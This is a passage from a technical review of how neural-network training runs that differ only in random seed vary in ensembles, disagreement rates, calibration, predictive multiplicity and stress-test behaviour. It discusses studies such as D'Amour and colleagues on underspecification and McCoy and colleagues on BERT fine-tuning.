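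Abe and colleagues tested the Bayesian reading. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. An ensemble's uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus the spread of their predictions. For example, if two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), their average uncertainty is 0.34 and their spread is 0.08. The ensemble's prediction is their average, (0.7, 0.3), which has an uncertainty of 0.42.

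In 13 ensembles of five networks each, Abe and colleagues found that members disagreed more on images from a different source than the training data. But this extra disagreement nearly vanished when they compared images with the same average member uncertainty. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most, or statistically insignificant. If the members were samples of the hypotheses that the data leave open, they should disagree more on unfamiliar images even at the same average uncertainty. An exact Bayesian calculation did show extra disagreement in the same comparison.

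They conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples, but take no position on whether an ensemble usefully approximates Bayesian averaging. The contrast is only suggestive, because exact calculations are feasible only for models much simpler than these networks. The experiment shows that most of the extra disagreement on unfamiliar images occurs where single networks are already unsure.

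### One larger network

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that performed almost identically overall. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer collection of similar images. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18, measured image by image, were also strongly correlated, at 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the newer ones. If the ensemble's advantage came from combining rival hypotheses, it should be harder to reproduce with a single network.

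The improvements from averaging predictions and from widening the network are correlated partly because both are measured from the same starting network. But the improvements from two ensembles with matching performance were no more correlated than those from an ensemble and a wider network, so averaging and widening seem to correct mostly the same mistakes. Adlam and Pennington's random-feature model behaves the same way, since both methods remove the part of the error that varies with the hidden weights.

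Abe and colleagues also tested networks on changed or newly collected images. For single networks, accuracy on the original test set largely predicts accuracy on these images. Ensembles followed the same trend, with coefficients that differed by at most 1 per cent, and combining different architectures did not change this. Ensembles did better on the new images, but only as well as one would expect of a single network with the same accuracy on the original test set. This comparison uses averages, so it could miss a few members that had learned a rule that transfers unusually well.

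In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether more disagreement would improve ensembles. They trained the members of nearly 600 ensembles jointly, with a term in the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement. Rewarding disagreement helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones such as ResNet-18. Penalising it usually did not harm ensembles of large networks and sometimes helped them.

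Their explanation is that strong networks are already right and confident about most images. If every member gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the members can disagree more only if some get worse. This is consistent with the identity, because the extra disagreement comes with a higher average error. The survey by Gillis and Trappenberg also says that diversity is guaranteed to help only if the other terms in the error stay fixed.

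Some ways of adding variety to an ensemble do not weaken its members. Abe and colleagues tested more than 1,000 further ensembles, built from 304 separately trained networks, and found that mixing architectures helped slightly. Using stronger members helped much more, even though stronger members disagreed less. Much of the ordinary disagreement between runs therefore disappears in better networks.

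Ensembles are still a reasonable choice in practice. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the "de facto gold standard" for measuring uncertainty, although they report that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. Abe and colleagues accept in their 2022 paper that averaging reliably improves networks and that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

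### A hundred members

Most of these experiments used ensembles of only four or five networks. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained 3,000 networks, 100 for each combination of ten designs and three image datasets. They examined the probability each network gave to the correct class of each test image. Members of an ensemble often gave very different probabilities for the same image, but the distributions of these probabilities over the whole test set were almost identical. Statistical tests on 1,000 images could rarely distinguish two members.

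This is a closer match than a similar error rate. Any score that depends only on the distribution of these probabilities, such as the average log loss, is nearly the same for every member. Such scores on held-out data therefore give engineers almost no reason to prefer one run, although the runs produce plainly different functions. Wang and Wang say they don't know why the distributions match so well.

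They also object to explaining ensembles by the gap between the ensemble's loss and the average member's loss. For losses such as squared error, that gap is never negative, even when one member beats the ensemble, as in the example with predictions of 12 and 16. The objection is fair but limited. If all members have the same distribution of probabilities, they also have the same loss, so the average member is as good as the best one. The finding therefore adds to the usual explanation more than it replaces it.

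The size of the gain follows from the overlap between errors. Suppose each member has a mean squared error of v, and the average product of two different members' errors is cv. An ensemble of M members then has an expected error of

v[c + (1 − c)/M].

An ensemble of five networks achieves 80 per cent of the error reduction that an infinite ensemble would, which helps explain why five is a popular size. The error that remains in an infinite ensemble, cv, is the average product of two members' errors, so two networks are enough to estimate how well a very large ensemble would do. Wang and Wang tested this with pairs from their 100 networks, and the estimates closely matched the large ensembles' actual Brier scores.

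Adding members to an ensemble cannot remove the shared error cv. Wang and Wang argue that enlarging a single network works differently, because it changes the probabilities the network gives to the right answers. Their argument is compatible with the correlations Abe and colleagues found, since the two methods can improve predictions on the same images in different ways.

### What an ensemble's gain proves

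When averaging lowers the squared error, the correlation c between the members' errors must be below 1, so the pipeline has returned different functions. This supports the second of the three claims, and D'Amour and colleagues are right to find that idea in the work on deep ensembles. But learning different functions is a much weaker condition than learning rival rules, which rely on different features of the input.

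An ensemble can be much more accurate than its members even when they all follow the same rule. Suppose five networks each compute the right answer from feature 1 and then add a small, independent random error. Averaging them removes 80 per cent of the squared error, although none of them uses a feature that the others ignore. The real networks in Shah and colleagues' ensemble also shared a rule, and the ensemble ignored the harder features.

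Ensemble members can follow different rules without averaging improving their held-out accuracy. In the two-feature model, a run that uses only feature 1 and a run that uses only the copy are both always right on held-out data, so their predictions have zero spread and the held-out results don't reveal that the runs differ. When the copy no longer matches feature 1, the ensemble does better than the average member but worse than the run that uses feature 1.

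## How much of the disagreement between runs is ordinary error?

If an image has a single right label, two runs can label it differently only if at least one is wrong. If each run is wrong on 10 per cent of held-out images, the two can disagree on at most 20 per cent, which happens when they never err on the same image. If they make identical mistakes, they never disagree. Summers and Dinneen's runs, with about 10 per cent error, disagreed on 10.7 per cent of images, and many other networks also disagree about as often as each of them errs.

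### Disagreement roughly equals error

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of identical classifiers on separate samples of the same kind of data. Each classifier fitted all its training examples. On new examples, the two agreed with each other about as often as each was right. This pattern appeared in image networks, kernel methods and decision trees, even when the classifiers were often wrong.

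Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result when both runs used the same training data and differed only in the seed. The table gives their averages for ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differs between the runs | Error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
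| Training data only | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of the data only | 33.5 | 30.2 |

Here, runs that share their training data disagree with each other about a tenth less often than each one errs. In some of the other experiments, error was up to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues had expected a much larger gap, because two networks trained on the same examples might make the same mistakes. The disagreement rate even followed small changes in error when they varied the width, depth or batch size. An engineer with plenty of unlabelled photographs could therefore estimate a network's error by training it twice and counting the disagreements.

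One possible explanation is that every run gets the easy images right and guesses at random on the hard ones. On a hard image, the first run's guess would then match a second run's guess as often as it matches the right label. Nakkiran and Bansal tested and rejected this explanation, because the two rates are equal on average over many images but not for each image.

With two classes, the average disagreement between runs can equal the average error even when the two rates differ on individual images. If a share p of runs gets an image right, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), and a single run is wrong with probability 1 − p. The disagreement rate is therefore 0.18 both for an image that 90 per cent of runs get right and for one that only 10 per cent get right, but the error rates are 0.10 and 0.90. In a set with nine images of the first kind for every one of the second,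 average disagreement and average error are both 0.18.

### Class-wise calibration

Jiang and colleagues prove that the balance follows from class-wise calibration, a property of the runs' votes. A pipeline has this property if, for every class and every share q, the class is correct for a share q of the images that a share q of runs assign to it. For example, of the images that 30 per cent of runs call a cat, 30 per cent must be cats.

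The proof is short for two classes, A and B. Take all the images that a share q of runs label A.

- Two runs disagree if the first says A and the second says B, or the reverse. The probability is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
- By calibration, a share q of these images really belong to A, and a run is wrong on each of them with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q belong to B, and a run is wrong on each of those with probability q. The error rate is again q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

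This is true for every q, so error and disagreement are also equal over all images together. With more classes, both equal the average of 1 minus the sum of the squared vote shares.

We can use the equality to work out how much of their error two runs share. If two runs of a two-class pipeline each have 10 per cent error and disagree on 10 per cent of images, then both are wrong on 5 per cent, and each is wrong alone on another 5 per cent. Each run is therefore right on half of the images that the other gets wrong.

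Some of those errors can be avoided without more data. On images where 90 per cent of runs predict A, a single run of a calibrated pipeline is wrong 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote of many runs always predicts A on these images and is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. The single run does worse because it gives the less likely answer on one image in ten.

The previous section's identity for squared error gives a similar result for any number of classes. If we write each run's label as a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others, the average squared error is twice the error rate and the spread equals the disagreement rate, as *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) also shows. If the error and disagreement rates are equal, averaging the votes of very many runs removes half of the squared error.

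### How far the calibration holds

The proof is sound, but it doesn't explain why a pipeline should be calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the calibration condition is so strong that the equality follows almost immediately. They also point out that the method is circular if it is meant to avoid labelling, because engineers can trust the disagreement rate as an estimate of error only if the votes are calibrated on the new data, and they need labels to check that. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the criticism, though they think calibration is probably a safe assumption when the new data come from the training distribution.

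Kirsch and Gal tested the assumption with 25 wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even within the CIFAR-10 test set. It was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so that relationship seems more reliable than the explanation based on calibration.

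Jiang and colleagues prove that error and disagreement differ by at most the calibration error, but this limit is loose. For the runs that differed only in their starting weights, the difference was 0.030 and the calibration error was 0.098.

They also tested the equality on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, training networks on one kind of picture and testing them on another. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately in all but three pairings: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. Nakkiran and Bansal had already warned that their version becomes less accurate away from the training distribution. The equality is therefore least dependable on new kinds of data, where engineers would most like to avoid collecting labels.

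Most of the evidence also comes from networks trained until they fit every training example, as *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) notes. The equality doesn't predict how large the disagreement will be, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) argues that none of this work gives conditions under which separately trained models will agree.

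### Lucky seeds

Two runs that disagree on hundreds of test images will usually have different test scores. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, asked whether the higher-scoring run is really better. He trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data, with 60,000 runs for each length. After 64 passes, the average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.15 percentage points. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

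Jordan then split the test images into two halves. Among runs trained for 64 passes, the one with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second. An engineer who trains many networks and keeps the one with the best test score would therefore gain almost nothing on new images.

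The reason seems to be that a run's errors on different images are almost independent. Across the 60,000 runs, 36.2 per cent got one particular image right and 60.7 per cent got another right. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97 per cent of runs would get both right, and in fact 21.83 per cent did. Among the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from independence by more than two percentage points. (This is independence between two images for one run. Two runs' errors on the same image overlap a great deal.)

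A run's test score is therefore like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, where each coin has its own bias and every run tosses the same coins. Some runs get more heads than others, but they would not keep getting more on a fresh set of coins. This probably also explains why a single pair of runs gives a good estimate of the average disagreement rate, which puzzled Jiang and colleagues. Chance differences on individual images mostly cancel out over thousands of images.

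Jordan uses the same idea to estimate how much accuracy varies on the whole distribution from which the test images came. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n the number of test images. If errors were exactly independent, the variance of the test score would be the sum of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) divided by n². Any variance beyond that must come from errors that tend to occur together, and these make one run better than another on new images too. The estimate of the true variance is

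n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)].

After 64 passes, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, compared with 0.145 expected under independence. The difference between their squares is about 0.0012, which gives a true standard deviation of 0.034 points. Jordan's figure, calculated from unrounded values, is 0.033. After 4 passes, the observed value was 0.56 and the expected value 0.22, so the true standard deviation was 0.52 points. Networks with little training really differ in quality, and nearly all of that difference disappears with further training.

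Calibration also predicts how much test scores should vary. Return to the two-class images that a share q of runs label A. Whichever class is right, the variance of a run's error on one such image is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate of 2q(1 − q). Averaging over n images with independent errors divides this by n, so

variance of the test score ≈ error / 2n.

With 10 per cent error and 10,000 test images, the variance is 0.000005, so the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points. With 1,000 test images, the standard deviation is 0.71 points, so a one-point gap between two seeds would be unremarkable.

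Jordan checked the formula on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and its predictions fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). For more than two classes, he proves only that the variance is at least the error divided by the product of n and the number of classes. For the ten-class CIFAR-10 networks, this gives a standard deviation of at least 0.075 points, half of what he observed.

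In the ten-class case, networks with the same error rate can differ in variance. Removing random alterations to the training images lowered accuracy to 87.5 per cent, and so did removing 80 per cent of the training data. But the networks trained without alterations had 3.5 times the variance of those trained on less data. They also made a better ensemble, with 91.2 per cent accuracy against 89.8. The step size that gave the highest accuracy also gave the lowest variance, and doubling it raised the variance in true accuracy about fivefold.

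### Runs that really do differ in accuracy

Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that seeds hardly affect accuracy. One was BERT-large, a language model from 2018, when fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points over 1,000 runs, compared with 0.21 points for the smaller BERT-base.

With BERT-large, it makes sense to train several times and keep the run with the best held-out score. The variation between these runs differs from underspecification as D'Amour and colleagues define it, because held-out data can identify the better runs.

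Shifted data are the more important exception. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy on five image collections.

| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (shifted) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (shifted) | 0.181 |
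| ImageNet-Sketch (shifted) | 0.257 |

The variance on sketches is about 57 times the variance on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Among 50 runs, at least one pair will typically differ by more than one point in accuracy on sketches.

ImageNet scores barely help identify the runs that are more accurate on shifted images. They explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy on any of the shifted collections, partly because true accuracy on ImageNet varied so little. Accuracy on one kind of shifted image was also a poor guide to accuracy on another. Accuracy on sketches had no detectable relationship with accuracy on ObjectNet, though it was weakly related to accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like pictures.

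Jordan says the cause of the extra variation is unknown, but he thinks the variation supports a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They studied a simple model whose predictions depend more on the starting weights when the input is unlike any in the training data. The two-feature model behaves the same way, because the difference d between the starting weights affects predictions only when the two features have different values.

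These results support the third claim, that runs with nearly equal held-out error behave differently in deployment, at least if deployment resembles these collections. But the differences are small, and they are averages over thousands of varied images, so they are a coarser measure than D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests of particular behaviours.

### Whether the variation is harmless

The first version of Jordan's paper, *Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023), called the variation between runs "Harmless and Inevitable" in its subtitle. Its abstract described variance as "less of a practical issue than previously thought". The later version contains neither phrase, although the first version already reported the exceptions.

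"Harmless" is a fair description for a researcher comparing the accuracy of two training methods, because each method's true accuracy hardly depends on the seed and the remaining noise comes from the size of the test set. The result is less welcome for an engineer worried about underspecification, because Jordan's runs are even closer in true accuracy than their test scores suggest, which makes it harder to choose between them.

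After 128 passes through the data, runs from two different seeds still gave different answers on 5.19 per cent of Jordan's test images. Changing a single starting weight by a tenth of a per cent produced almost as much disagreement, 5.14 per cent, which confirms Summers and Dinneen's finding. With short training, the small change had less effect than a new seed. If the inputs were loan applications, changing the seed would change the answer for about one applicant in twenty.

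If the votes are calibrated, runs disagree mostly about cases that the pipeline cannot predict reliably, and any single predictor will get many of those cases wrong. In that sense, much of the disagreement is ordinary error, which is a reasonable defence of the pipeline. But the applicant can still object that the seed has nothing to do with the application, and that the lender could have used a majority vote, which is wrong less often and depends less on chance.

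### Churn and predictive multiplicity

Engineers call this kind of disagreement churn, particularly when a newly trained model replaces an old one. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as the region between two models' decision boundaries, where the two models give the same input different labels. Two models can have exactly the same accuracy and a lot of churn, because gains on some inputs cancel losses on others.

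Predictive multiplicity is a related idea that covers models no training run need ever return. Marx and colleagues, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), start with the most accurate classifier of a given type and consider every rival whose error is at most slightly higher. They measure two things:

- Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if one rival replaced the original classifier.
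- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one rival would change.

Suppose ten people apply for loans, and three rival models each reverse the decision for a different two people. Each rival changes 20 per cent of the decisions (the discrepancy), and together they change 60 per cent (the ambiguity).

On data about criminal reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a competing model with at most one percentage point more error that changed the prediction for 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, at least one such model gave a different prediction. On a related dataset about violent reoffending, this share, called the ambiguity, was 72.9 per cent for African-Americans and 37.2 per cent for white people.

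These were linear classifiers, and Marx and colleagues searched for the rivals that differed most. Retraining with new seeds would probably have revealed almost none of this disagreement. Jordan found that repeated runs of a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10 had almost identical accuracy, and attributes this to their reaching the same solution. Predictive multiplicity therefore measures disagreement among models that fit the data about equally well, whether or not the pipeline would produce them, while churn between seeds is limited to the models it does produce. For example, the two-feature pipeline that always starts from zero has predictive multiplicity but no churn.

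Worst-case figures can exaggerate the risk to any one person. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) instead calculates each person's flip probability, the chance that a randomly chosen near-optimal model would give them a different prediction from the best possible model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that the number of good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, so arbitrariness may be far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests, even when many distinct models do equally well.

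An arbitrary prediction also doesn't always lead to an arbitrary decision, because in many institutions a person makes the final choice. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), earlier research generally did not test whether differences between models affect what those people decide. Its field experiment in selective college admissions tests this by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees.

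Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues measured the problem for neural networks on medical images in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). They took networks already trained on ImageNet, gave the last layer new random weights and trained the whole network. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of dataset and architecture, changing only the random weights. Of the 1,000 networks in the main experiments, only two were significantly less accurate than the best network in their group. Small test sets can hide real differences, though, so this doesn't prove that the others were equally good.

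The share of images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2 per cent for one set of blood-cell networks to 50 per cent for one set of breast-ultrasound networks. An image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 networks differs from the rest, so two of the breast-ultrasound networks could disagree about far fewer than half of the patients. If each network had an independent 5 per cent chance of differing from the majority on an image, at least one of the 50 would do so 92 per cent of the time.

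Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a smaller and a larger version of one architecture. On two datasets, the larger version was 4.4 points more accurate, and the share of images with unanimous predictions rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three, both measures barely changed. This is roughly what we would expect from the equality of disagreement and error.

Lockfisch and colleagues recommend using several networks and referring a case to a doctor when the networks do not agree well enough. This catches many of the predictions that depend on the seed. They also found images that all 50 networks get wrong in the same way, which this method cannot catch.

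## When do runs that score alike on held-out data come apart in deployment?

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour and colleagues, reports the best-known experiments on the third claim, that runs with nearly equal held-out error behave differently in deployment.

### Retraining and stress tests

Engineers run one pipeline several times, changing only the seed or some other detail that should not matter, and confirm that the resulting predictors have nearly equal held-out error. They then stress-test each predictor on inputs chosen to probe behaviour that held-out error does not measure. They might measure error separately for patients with different skin types, use photographs from a camera that supplied none of the pipeline's data, or change the gender of a person in a sentence and record whether the output changes.

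Any two runs will differ a little on any test, so D'Amour and colleagues ask how large the variation is, whether held-out error predicts it, and whether it is systematic.

The size of the spread between runs is hard to judge on small groups because their scores are noisy. By the earlier formula for calibrated two-class pipelines, runs with 10 per cent error have test scores with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points on 100 patients, even if no run is truly better than another. A wide spread on a small group of patients therefore means little without a comparison to the spread on a random group of the same size.

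If runs with lower held-out error also did better on the stress test, engineers could keep the run with the best held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues therefore check that held-out and stress-test performance are only weakly related. But Jordan showed that most of the difference between fully trained runs' held-out scores is noise, so the measured relationship could be weak even if a run's true accuracy predicts its stress-test result. Engineers still couldn't use true accuracy to choose a run, because they only have the measured accuracy.

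The argument depends most on whether the variation between runs is systematic. If two runs make scattered mistakes on different stress-test inputs, those mistakes may only be the ordinary error described in the previous section. But if one run consistently relies on a person's gender and another mostly ignores it, they have learned different things.

### Fifty image networks

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On strongly pixelated copies of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. D'Amour and Heller write that performance on some corrupted images varied "by orders of magnitude more" than on ordinary ones. For pixelation, this is true of the variance, which is nearly 500 times as large, but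 not of the standard deviation.

Some of these networks are more accurate on pixelated images than others, and the variation is certainly too large to be noise. The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so if a network's errors on different images were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points in an accuracy of about 20 per cent. On the ordinary images, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.19 points, so the observed standard deviation of 0.11 points could be chance.

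However, the average accuracy on pixelated images was 19.7 per cent. It helps to write the accuracy of run i on the stress test as

average held-out accuracy − G + uᵢ,

where G is the loss common to all runs and uᵢ is the part that depends on the seed and averages zero. Here G is 56.2 points and uᵢ has a standard deviation of 2.4. If the uᵢ follow a bell curve, the best of 50 runs will typically be about 5.4 points above the average. An engineer who somehow knew which seed was best would get a network with about 25 per cent accuracy, and would recover less than a tenth of what pixelation took away.

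The abstract of the 2020 paper calls underspecification "a key reason" for poor behaviour in deployment. On pixelated images, though, variation between seeds accounts for very little of the poor behaviour. The rest could come from a structural conflict, if the best predictor for sharp photographs has to use fine detail that pixelation destroys, or from an inductive bias that leads every run to the same fragile features, as in the two-feature pipeline that always starts from zero. D'Amour and Heller note that people do not find such shifts challenging, so a predictor that handles both kinds of image presumably exists, though it might not match the networks' accuracy on sharp photographs.

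Using a larger model, a much larger dataset and a shared starting point did not make runs interchangeable. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a larger image model 30 times, each time starting from the same weights, which Google had pretrained on 300 million images. They report a similar pattern of variation, even though the runs differed only in their fine-tuning.

There also seems to be no seed that gives better results on shifted data in general. D'Amour and Heller compared one ResNet-50 with the others on pixelated, low-contrast, blurred and brightened images, and its result on one test did not reliably predict its result on another. This fits Jordan's finding that accuracy on sketches was unrelated to accuracy on another shifted collection. An engineer who chose the run that did best on pixelated images could therefore get one that does badly on blurred images.

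### Cameras, skin types, gender and genes

Pixelation is an artificial disturbance, but hospitals do buy new cameras, so D'Amour and colleagues' medical experiments are closer to deployment. They trained 10 networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. According to D'Amour and Heller, the seed affected performance on the new camera more than standard tests would have suggested.

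They also trained 10 networks to recognise skin conditions from photographs and scored them separately by skin type. Overall accuracy was stable, but accuracy within some groups varied with the seed. This evidence is statistically weaker than that from the retinal networks because small groups produce noisy scores. Some of the skin-type labels may also be wrong, since laypeople trained by dermatologists estimated them from old photographs.

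Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of spread. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Between two such groups, one spread must be roughly twice the other before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Both were research pipelines, tested only on randomly held-out data. D'Amour and Heller point out that medical guidelines already recommend testing on data from other sources, and regulators impose further requirements. The experiments therefore show that a held-out test is not enough for medical use, but they don't show that approved medical products vary in this way.

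For language, D'Amour and colleagues started one stage earlier, pretraining BERT five times with different seeds. They then fine-tuned each model 20 times per task, which gave 100 predictors for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. In the stress test, a predictor compares a sentence about someone in a given occupation with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. A predictor that relies on stereotypes will rate "a nurse is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". D'Amour and colleagues measured how strongly this preference correlated with the real share of women in each occupation.

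The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs. The share of women in an occupation therefore linearly explains 9 per cent of the variance in one predictor's preferences and 49 per cent in another's. Because each correlation summarises a pattern across many occupations, it is better evidence of a systematic difference than a count of scattered mistakes would be. The seed changed how much a predictor relied on gender, but all 100 predictors showed the pattern, since even the lowest correlation was well above zero.

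D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences among networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Some runs relied more on the patient's physiology and others more on hospital practices, such as the timing of test orders.

Their example from genetics uses risk scores, which add up the small effects of many DNA variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so within one population, any variant in such a cluster predicts a disease or trait about as well as the others. Without using neural networks or varying training seeds, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores by choosing one variant at random from each cluster. The scores performed similarly in the population used to build them, but their performance varied more in other populations, where the variants in a cluster are less strongly correlated. This is almost exactly the two-feature model, in which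 a feature and its copy are interchangeable until they differ in deployment.

### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In an earlier paper, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a much wider spread than any of these. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs began from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

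On ordinary MNLI examples, accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. Two runs gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples on average, so their rate of disagreement was less than half the error rate of any single run. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This works for "The authors were supported by the tourists", which implies that the tourists supported the authors, but not for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like the second, which swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent across runs.

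That range covers only one of the 30 kinds of sentence pair in HANS, though people often quote it as if it covered them all. Results for other kinds were very different. The table shows five kinds for which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| What the first sentence contains | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object in swapped roles | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
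| A prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| A relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| A conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| A passive verb | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The average run scores below that on every row, and even the best runs score only moderately above it. So in this experiment, too, the runs share a large failure but also differ from one another. On passives they hardly differ, because all 100 runs accept nearly every false inference.

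The runs McCoy and colleagues compared differed in more than how readily they answered "yes, it follows". Taking the five kinds together, the worst run accepted 95 per cent of the false inferences. Every run accepted between 93 and 98 per cent of the true inferences in the matching part of HANS, so the worst run hardly distinguished true from false. The best run accepted only 45 per cent of the false inferences but still at least 93 per cent of the true ones, so it had learned something about sentence structure that the worst run had not.

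Earlier studies had found similar variation in artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite Weber and colleagues, who trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All scored above 99 per cent on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on some new kinds of sequence ranged from close to zero to over 90 per cent. The experimenters in such studies had deliberately left certain examples out of the training sets. Nobody had designed MNLI that way, so the BERT result is more relevant to practice.

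McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many equally attractive local minima, so the one a run reaches depends more or less arbitrarily on the seed, but they did not examine the loss surface in their experiment. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports later work that found the better and worse runs in separate loss basins.

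### Correlated test sentences

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs, but a computer generated them from a small number of templates. Many differ only in whether they mention a doctor or a lawyer. A run that gets one of them wrong will probably get hundreds of others wrong too. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* that this repetition is the main reason scores on such tests vary so much.

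Like Jordan, they split the variance between runs into the part expected if errors on different examples were independent and the part due to errors that occur together. Ten runs of BERT-base gave these results:

| Test set | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Standard deviation expected if errors were independent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Questions about quantities, from real texts | 0.66 | 0.59 |
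| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Questions about numbers, generated by rules | 3.76 | 0.33 |

Independent errors would account for more than half of the variance in accuracy on MNLI but less than half a per cent of it on HANS, so accuracy on the 30,000 HANS pairs varies as much as it would on about 130 independent pairs. Although both sets of questions about numbers test numerical reasoning, answers to the generated questions change together far more than answers to the real ones.

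Zhou and colleagues are clearly right about the arithmetic, but a larger test set would not remove the effect of correlated examples. Thirty million pairs from the same templates would give almost the same spread as thirty thousand. The part of the spread due to errors that occur together is also essentially what Jordan treats as the real difference between runs, so Zhou and colleagues have shown where that difference comes from without explaining it away.

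Their objection does bear on how much the difference matters. Suppose half of all runs learn to handle the passive and the other half get every passive sentence wrong. On a test made entirely of passives, each run scores 0 or 100, and the standard deviation is 50 points. If passives make up 1 per cent of the sentences in deployment, the same runs differ by one point, and the standard deviation is half a point. A stress test can show that two runs differ on a certain kind of input, but someone also has to find out how common that input is and how much harm a mistake on it does.

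Answers might change together across runs because the runs differ in how well they learned grammar, or merely because sentences from the same template look alike. If the second explanation is right, a run's success on one template should be little help in predicting its success on another.

Across McCoy and colleagues' runs, average accuracy over the five kinds of sentence in the earlier table had a standard deviation of 12 points. It would have been about 6 points if accuracy on the five kinds had varied independently between runs, and 13 if it had been perfectly correlated. This implies an average correlation of roughly 0.8, so runs that handled swapped subjects and objects well tended to handle prepositional phrases and relative clauses well too. The templates share a vocabulary, which may account for some of the correlation, but one that high suggests that the runs differ in something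 more general than their response to one pattern of words.

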